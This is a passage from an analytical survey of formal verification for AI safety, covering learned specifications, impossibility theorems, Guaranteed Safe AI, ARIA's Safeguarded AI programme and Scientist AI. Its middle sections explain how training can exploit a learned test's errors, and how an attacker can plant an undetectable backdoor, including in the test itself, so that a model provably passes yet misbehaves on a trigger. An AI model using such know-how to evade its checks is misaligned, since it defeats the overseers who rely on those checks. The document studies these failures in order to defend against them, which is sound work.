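Researchers have already put networks into specifications on a small scale. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a rule for a self-driving car: if the camera image shows a stop sign, the controller must brake. Since ranges of pixel values can't define a stop sign, they propose training a second network, g, to recognise one, and requiring that

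if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The experiments use a simpler rule: whenever g recognises a particular traffic sign in an image, the classifier f must also classify the image as that sign. The images were 16 × 16 pixels. The classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and g had three hidden layers of five. An adapted version of an existing verifier proved the rule in all 50 cases (ten kinds of sign, with five pairs of networks for each). On handwritten digits, where both networks had three layers of ten neurons, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out.

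Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution made the traffic-sign rule easy to satisfy. A rule of this form also holds trivially if g never outputs "yes", so the proof needs a separate check that g recognises real signs.

Another difficulty is that the rule covers every possible image, most of which are noise. To exclude the noise, Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images, and apply a rule only to images it reproduces closely. They checked 2,000 times whether a classifier is always confident about such images, and the verifier found a counterexample every time. They had not trained any of the classifiers to obey the rules, so these failures are weak evidence of what training against a learned test could achieve.

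A network can also define which inputs the specification covers. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) trains a generative model G that takes a photograph and a list of numbers z, and returns the photograph with a realistic change such as fog. The classifier must give the right label to every image that G produces while z stays within δ standard deviations of its average for that photograph. Joining G to the classifier gives one network, in which only z varies.

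The last layer of G uses S-shaped functions instead of ReLUs, one for each of the 784 pixels of a digit or the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The verifier first encloses each function between straight lines. When it finds a counterexample, it checks whether the real network fails there too. If it does not, the verifier draws tighter lines around that point and tries again.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many they could certify:

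| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Handwritten digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | Shear (a sideways slant) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

These classifiers had ordinary training, and even δ = 0.5 covers only conditions close to the average fog.

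Training the classifier on slanted digits as well raised the share of digits certified at δ = 0.1 from 62.4 to 86.6 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 97.9 to 97.2 per cent. Two other training methods gave almost the same accuracy on slanted digits, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent, but the verifier certified 37.0 per cent of digits for one and 73.8 per cent for the other, a difference that testing alone would not have shown.

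The guarantee covers only the changes that G has learned. If G learned fog from daytime photographs, for example, the proof doesn't cover fog at night. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this warning and recommends inspecting both the changes that G has learned and the counterexamples that the verifier finds.

Specifications like these are becoming routine for verifiers, at least on small networks. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark that joins a generative model of slanted digits to a classifier, and the 2026 competition still used it. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new file format, released in 2026, lets one specification refer to several networks.

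*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) defines concepts for the image classifier ResNet18 using CLIP, a much larger model that represents images and phrases as vectors in a shared space. A rule might require that whenever the classifier labels an image "truck", the image scores higher for "metallic" than for "furry". The verifier checks such rules over a box of the classifier's internal vectors, because most possible images are meaningless and a proof over all of them would usually fail. The proof therefore leaves out the layers that turn an image into those vectors, and it relies on CLIP's representation of concepts such as "metallic".

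### How training can exploit the test's errors

If the car's controller and the stop-sign detector both miss a sign with a sticker on it, the proof still succeeds, because the braking rule allows the controller to accelerate when the detector outputs "no". Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the detector on different data from the controller, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply such detectors as a common standard.

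That helps against shared mistakes, but training against a test creates a further problem. Suppose training could produce any of a million models, and 1,000 harmful ones earn a higher reward than every harmless one. A test that wrongly passes one harmful model in 100 would pass about ten of these. If training picks the model with the highest reward among those that pass, it will pick one of those ten. To lower the chance of picking a harmful model to about 1 per cent, the test would need an error rate of one in 100,000 on these 1,000 models. Real training doesn't search this thoroughly, but more powerful training comes closer.

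Training also adjusts the model by following gradients through the test's weights, much as attack programs do to find adversarial examples. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that all current learned systems are vulnerable to such attacks, even game-playing systems with superhuman skill, and that this causes serious problems for existing alignment proposals. A proof that the model passes the test on every input doesn't help, because the test is wrong on some of those inputs.

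One reply is to make the test conservative, so that it rejects anything doubtful, but a stricter limit may not be enough. Suppose a model recommends doses of a drug, and anything above 10 milligrams is dangerous. The test learned from doses between 0 and 20 and correctly rejects those above 10, but it happens to accept everything above 100. If its limit were lowered to 8, a model that always recommends 150 would still get a certificate. Rejecting every dose outside the range of the training examples would fix this error.

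Deciding what counts as unfamiliar is easy for a single number, but for text it requires another learned test, which makes its own errors. A strict test of acceptable behaviour also reduces performance, although a model can always pass it if refusing to answer counts as acceptable.

The other reply is to replace "harmless" with a narrower property. For example, a program can enforce a rule that an agent never sends money to an account outside an approved list, without any learned test. If part of a judgement can be stated exactly, developers can also use that part to check the learned test, for instance by proving that it rejects every dose above 10. But narrow properties do not settle the first of Hubinger's conditions. An agent that keeps to the approved accounts can still do harm in other ways, and someone has to argue, without a proof, that the chosen properties together make the agent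 safe.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Hubinger gave Rice's theorem as one reason not to test for deception directly. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The idea of the proof is to turn any program P into a new one that runs P silently and then prints "harm". The new program prints "harm" exactly when P finishes. A perfect detector of programs that print "harm" could be used to decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

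The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory, and that the detector must be right about all of them. A ReLU network performs a fixed number of operations, so its properties are decidable, though deciding them often takes an enormous amount of computation. An agent that can run code and store notes without limit is a general program, so the theorem applies again. But its developer needs a proof for only one system and can choose a system that can be proved, for instance by stopping the agent after 1,000 steps. A detector may also return "unknown", as sound verifiers do.

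*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to guardrails, programs that decide which of an agent's programs may run on a computer. It proves that no guardrail can block every dangerous program and let every harmless one run. The title overstates this result, because a guardrail that runs only programs with a checked proof of safety blocks every dangerous program, though it also blocks some harmless ones. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist is enough, because infinitely many programs are dangerous, but this doesn't count against a list of permitted programs.

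In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the argument, which extends a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Suppose a checker accepted a proof of such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find that one and print x. But this program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. So some true statements of this form have no proof that the checker accepts.

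However, these statements are about the length of programs, and enforcing a policy doesn't require proving anything about that. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" covers infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet a one-line filter enforces it perfectly. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow from the proof. It would also be hard to reconcile with the filter that compares a chatbot with a guide model, because that filter limits the chance of any given off-topic answer under every prompt.

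A second theorem extends the claim to prompts of limited length. One case of its proof relies on a false statement, which no sound checker can prove, so that case doesn't produce an unprovable truth. NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and plan for failures is still sensible. The attacks that Vassilev cites, which succeed against agents almost every time, support this advice much better than the theorem does.

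The results about backdoors are a more serious obstacle. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Wurm studies whether some trigger built from a fixed set of values makes a ReLU network misbehave on every input in a given set. This is harder to decide than robustness, which depends only on whether a bad input exists, because the same trigger must work for all the inputs. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier cannot settle the backdoor question in general. Like the other hardness results for ReLU networks, this one is about the worst case.

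Wurm also describes a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that doesn't depend on the worst case. They showed how someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient procedure can tell the network from an honestly trained one. Their theorem relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers a particular construction. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates such backdoors by accident.

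The theorem also implies that no fast, sound verifier can certify that honestly trained networks of this kind have no backdoor. If a verifier could certify most of them, it would distinguish them from networks with a backdoor, which a sound verifier never certifies, and the theorem rules this out.

Developers can avoid this problem by choosing a different kind of network before training starts. Certified training produces many networks that fast verifiers can handle, and a buyer can refuse any network that comes without a certificate. The buyer then doesn't have to detect backdoors, because a sound verifier never certifies a network whose backdoor breaks the specification. A network's architecture can also guarantee that it meets a specification, as in the LHCb trigger networks, which are built to be monotone.

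But the certificate has to cover the trigger. A proof that covers only small changes to each pixel doesn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a stop sign. And when the specification contains a learned test, an attacker can plant the backdoor in the test instead. The model would then provably pass the test on every input and still misbehave whenever the trigger appears.

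## Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

A learned test checks only a model's output, but the harm usually comes later, when a patient takes the recommended drug or a grid operator opens a switch. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes specifying these later effects directly and proving limits on them. It uses the name Guaranteed Safe AI for any approach that does this with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, also ran Safeguarded AI, a British government programme based on the same idea.

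### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what may happen next. The specification ψ takes the AI's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, together with the world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or bounds this number. The system is guaranteed safe if

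ψ(π, m) lies in the permitted range,

for example above 0.999999. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public set that range by collective deliberation.

The world model may return a range of probabilities instead of a single one when the exact value is unknown. If the probability of a late delivery is between 1 and 5 per cent, the verifier has to use whichever value in that range is worst for safety. The stability proofs for drones are a small working example of the framework, with the equations of motion as the world model and convergence to hovering as the specification.

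The framework does not depend on how developers build the AI. The verifier can check a whole policy once or act as a gatekeeper that checks each output before it takes effect, so the proof may cover the model itself or only its outputs.

### Levels for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are independent, so the entries in a row don't belong together:

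| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
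| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic that refers to concepts learned by networks | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed; the property holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
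| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The ACAS Xu rules are level 3 specifications, and the verifiers that prove a network follows them are at level 9. A braking rule that relies on a learned stop-sign detector is a level 4 specification. Formal proofs don't need a level 10 verifier, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no person could read.

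The paper places hand-written world models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which seems generous. The equations for the lidar drone assume a perfectly flat floor, and nobody has proved that they follow from physics, so level 3 fits them better. A high level for one part also can't make up for a low level in another, because a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator.

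### A firewall as a worked case

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. The firewall would secure a connection between two fixed points. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet.

Suppose a control room sends numbered commands to a pump, each with a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. The firewall at the pump stores the number of the last command it accepted and passes on a new command only if the code is valid and the number is higher.

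The world model lets an attacker send any bits at any time, including recordings of earlier messages. It also assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and that each attempt to forge a 128-bit code succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The specification is that every command reaching the pump came from the control room and arrives at most once.

The proof needs a condition that stays true after every message: the stored number is at least as high as that of every command passed on so far. A replayed command therefore always fails the number check. An attacker who wants to get anything else through has to forge a code, so after N attempts

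chance of a false command ≤ N · 2⁻¹²⁸.

For a trillion attempts this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. An AI can write both the firewall and the proof, and a small proof checker then confirms that the firewall behaves this way for every sequence of bits. No neural network runs in the finished firewall.

The world model is simple because nobody has to predict what the attacker will do, but it omits some attacks, such as cutting the connection, stealing the key or tricking an operator into sending a bad command. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, supply-chain attacks and physical side channels from what it calls "pure cyber". It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost.

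### What ARIA planned and what it now funds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, has a £59 million budget for Safeguarded AI. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, a much larger aim than secure firewalls. Success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

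The plan was divided into tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the theory behind the tools, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Together they were to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a budget of £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces, enough for three to six teams. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine more teams received funding to prepare applications.

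For machine learning, ARIA (2025) planned to spend up to £1 million on preparing proposals and then award £18 million to a single organisation. It cancelled the grant in late 2025, close to the application deadline. Dalrymple explained that the programme would more likely than not have chosen nobody, because "many of these capabilities" now seemed likely to arrive soon without its help. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

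According to its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned second phase on cyber-physical systems, such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA considers falsified. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

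ARIA expected to fund three to six teams to build verified software, plus one team to attack it. It has since announced £22 million for eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call sets out eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the attackers try to break it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process. This design is sensible because a successful attack on proved code would reveal a gap in the specification or the assumptions.

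The call set 1 September 2026 as the start date for the first projects, so they have had little time to produce results. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed. One application team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models. It is now testing solutions with industrial partners. None of the results ARIA describes is yet a deployed AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee.

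Dalrymple's forecast about AI capabilities has held up well. Anthropic published its proofs for 123 software libraries within a year. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved key security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. For comparison, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years.

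But the cancelled grant was also meant to develop a general workflow for putting guarantees around AI systems. The programme now mostly uses AI to make other software safe. That work is useful and probably more achievable, but the programme no longer tests the original claim directly.

### Proofs in the hardware

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal for provably compliant systems relies on guarantees about the machinery around the AI. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, the proposal starts with simple devices such as sensors, memory and processors. Each device has a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Larger systems combine these devices, and their proofs rely on the proofs of the parts.

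They start at the physical level because attackers have broken verified software through the hardware it runs on. In some memory chips, for example, reading one row of cells rapidly enough can change the bits in the next row. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover such an attack.

A chip could provably stop working when its licence expires, when it leaves a permitted area or when someone sends a shutdown signal. A DNA synthesiser could provably reject requests to make certain pathogens. In each case the proof is about the surrounding system, so it holds whatever model is running. But the expiry rule doesn't limit what a model does while the licence is valid, and restricting one synthesiser doesn't stop an attacker from using another.

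The proposal also includes replacing neural networks with ordinary programs that verifiers can check. AI could write these programs directly, or interpretability tools could extract them from trained networks. Writing them directly looks far more promising today, since ARC still can't fully explain a trained network with 432 weights.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. It would produce theories to explain the available data, then weigh those theories to answer questions. It could also block another AI's proposed action if it estimates that the probability of harm is too high.

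Calculating the probability of every theory would take far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training a network to sample theories in proportion to their probability. They also describe favouring theories that survive translation into ordinary language and back, so that people can inspect them. They place the resulting world model at level 2, or at level 4 if it passes further checks.

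Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore derived a more cautious rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The rule multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, selects the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's predicted chance of harm as the limit.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and put the chance of harm at 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.006, 0.06 and 0.05, so the rule picks the second theory and gives a limit of 0.2. The weighted average would be 0.116.

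The limit is valid if the true theory is the most probable one. The chosen theory's product is then at least as large as the true theory's, and its probability is no higher, so it must predict at least as much harm. The true theory becomes the most probable after enough independent observations, provided it is among the candidates. Before then, the rule can fail. For example, if the third theory is true, the chance of harm is 0.5, well above the limit.

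Scientist AI therefore estimates the risk of each proposed action, but neither the guard nor the model it guards has a formal proof. The estimate should improve with more computation, but nobody knows how large its error is at any given moment. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI allows guarantees of this kind, but the same paper's scale places sampling that only converges eventually at level 6, below the level it requires for strong guarantees.

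### Whether the world can be modelled

Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the most direct case against these plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof concerns symbols, and its conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered pathogens, involve systems like the human body, and nobody can model such systems in enough detail or measure their starting conditions precisely enough. Even after a correct proof, a machine would need continuing physical inspection, because someone could alter it.

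Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They note that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least

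(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error probability ε of one in a thousand per day, the guarantee falls to 97 per cent after a month and 69 per cent after a year. This supports their advice to approve systems for limited periods and to switch to a backup when a monitor detects that the model no longer fits. However, calculating the guarantee requires knowing ε. Engineers can estimate it for a pump from years of records, but no comparable records exist for the effects of a new kind of AI on an economy.

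A related reply is to assume nothing about human behaviour, as with the attacker in the firewall example, and require safety whatever people do. This works when nothing people do can violate the property being proved. It fails for a chatbot that gives advice, because people could respond to almost any sentence in a harmful way, so the verifier would have to reject almost everything.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that anyone can build a world model suitable for a proof, because a proof has to cover every way an action could go wrong, whereas an attack needs only one plan that works. The AI's own world model may also be encoded in weights that nobody can audit.

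Their last reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to write world models even for systems that nobody can verify, but it doesn't make the method's guarantees any stronger.

### Whether harm can be defined

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition of harm. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient with a quality of life of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another treatment would have given 0.8. The doctor caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. The definition is mathematically clear, but applying it requires choosing a default, and people disagree about what patients are entitled to expect.

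Safety itself is hard to specify, so the usual approach is to prove a simpler property that tends to accompany it. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" warns that such substitutes can fail once a capable system optimises for them, and that learned specifications have the same problem. It recommends specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. It also suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. For example, a rule that a car must keep its distance is easier to write than a definition of a pedestrian in pixels.

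These replies work well where the harm is narrow and physical. A synthesiser can check orders against a list of known pathogens, but screening for "any sequence that could be dangerous" would require the model of human biology that Dickson considers out of reach. AI can help by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict, but someone still has to decide which is right.

### Whether guaranteed systems can compete

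A developer who waits for a proof may lose customers to one who doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall, because later systems can reuse specifications and verification tools. They add that proofs could help rival countries trust each other, much as inspections did under nuclear treaties.

Reuse is a convincing argument for verifying software, because thousands of products can share one verified library and security is part of what their buyers want. The argument is weaker for general assistants, which would need new specifications for each context and would have to refuse whenever the verifier returned "unknown".

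ARIA's experience supports the objection. In its revised thesis, ARIA judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that frontier AI has progressed faster than expected. The agency responded by strengthening society's defences, which helps even if nobody else adopts its methods.

### Official assessments

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which AI safety researchers drew up after an international conference, supports research on methods with quantitative guarantees but says these methods cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier systems.

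Official documents from 2026 are no more optimistic about proofs for whole models. NIST favours continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their defences. According to Ammann's thesis, it may not be possible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and learned certificates, such as neural Lyapunov functions, are a more promising approach.

The thesis also lists open questions, including how much the programme can gain from AI agents, which depends on how aligned and reliable those agents are. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof from an untrustworthy agent, but it can't make the agent look for a valid one.
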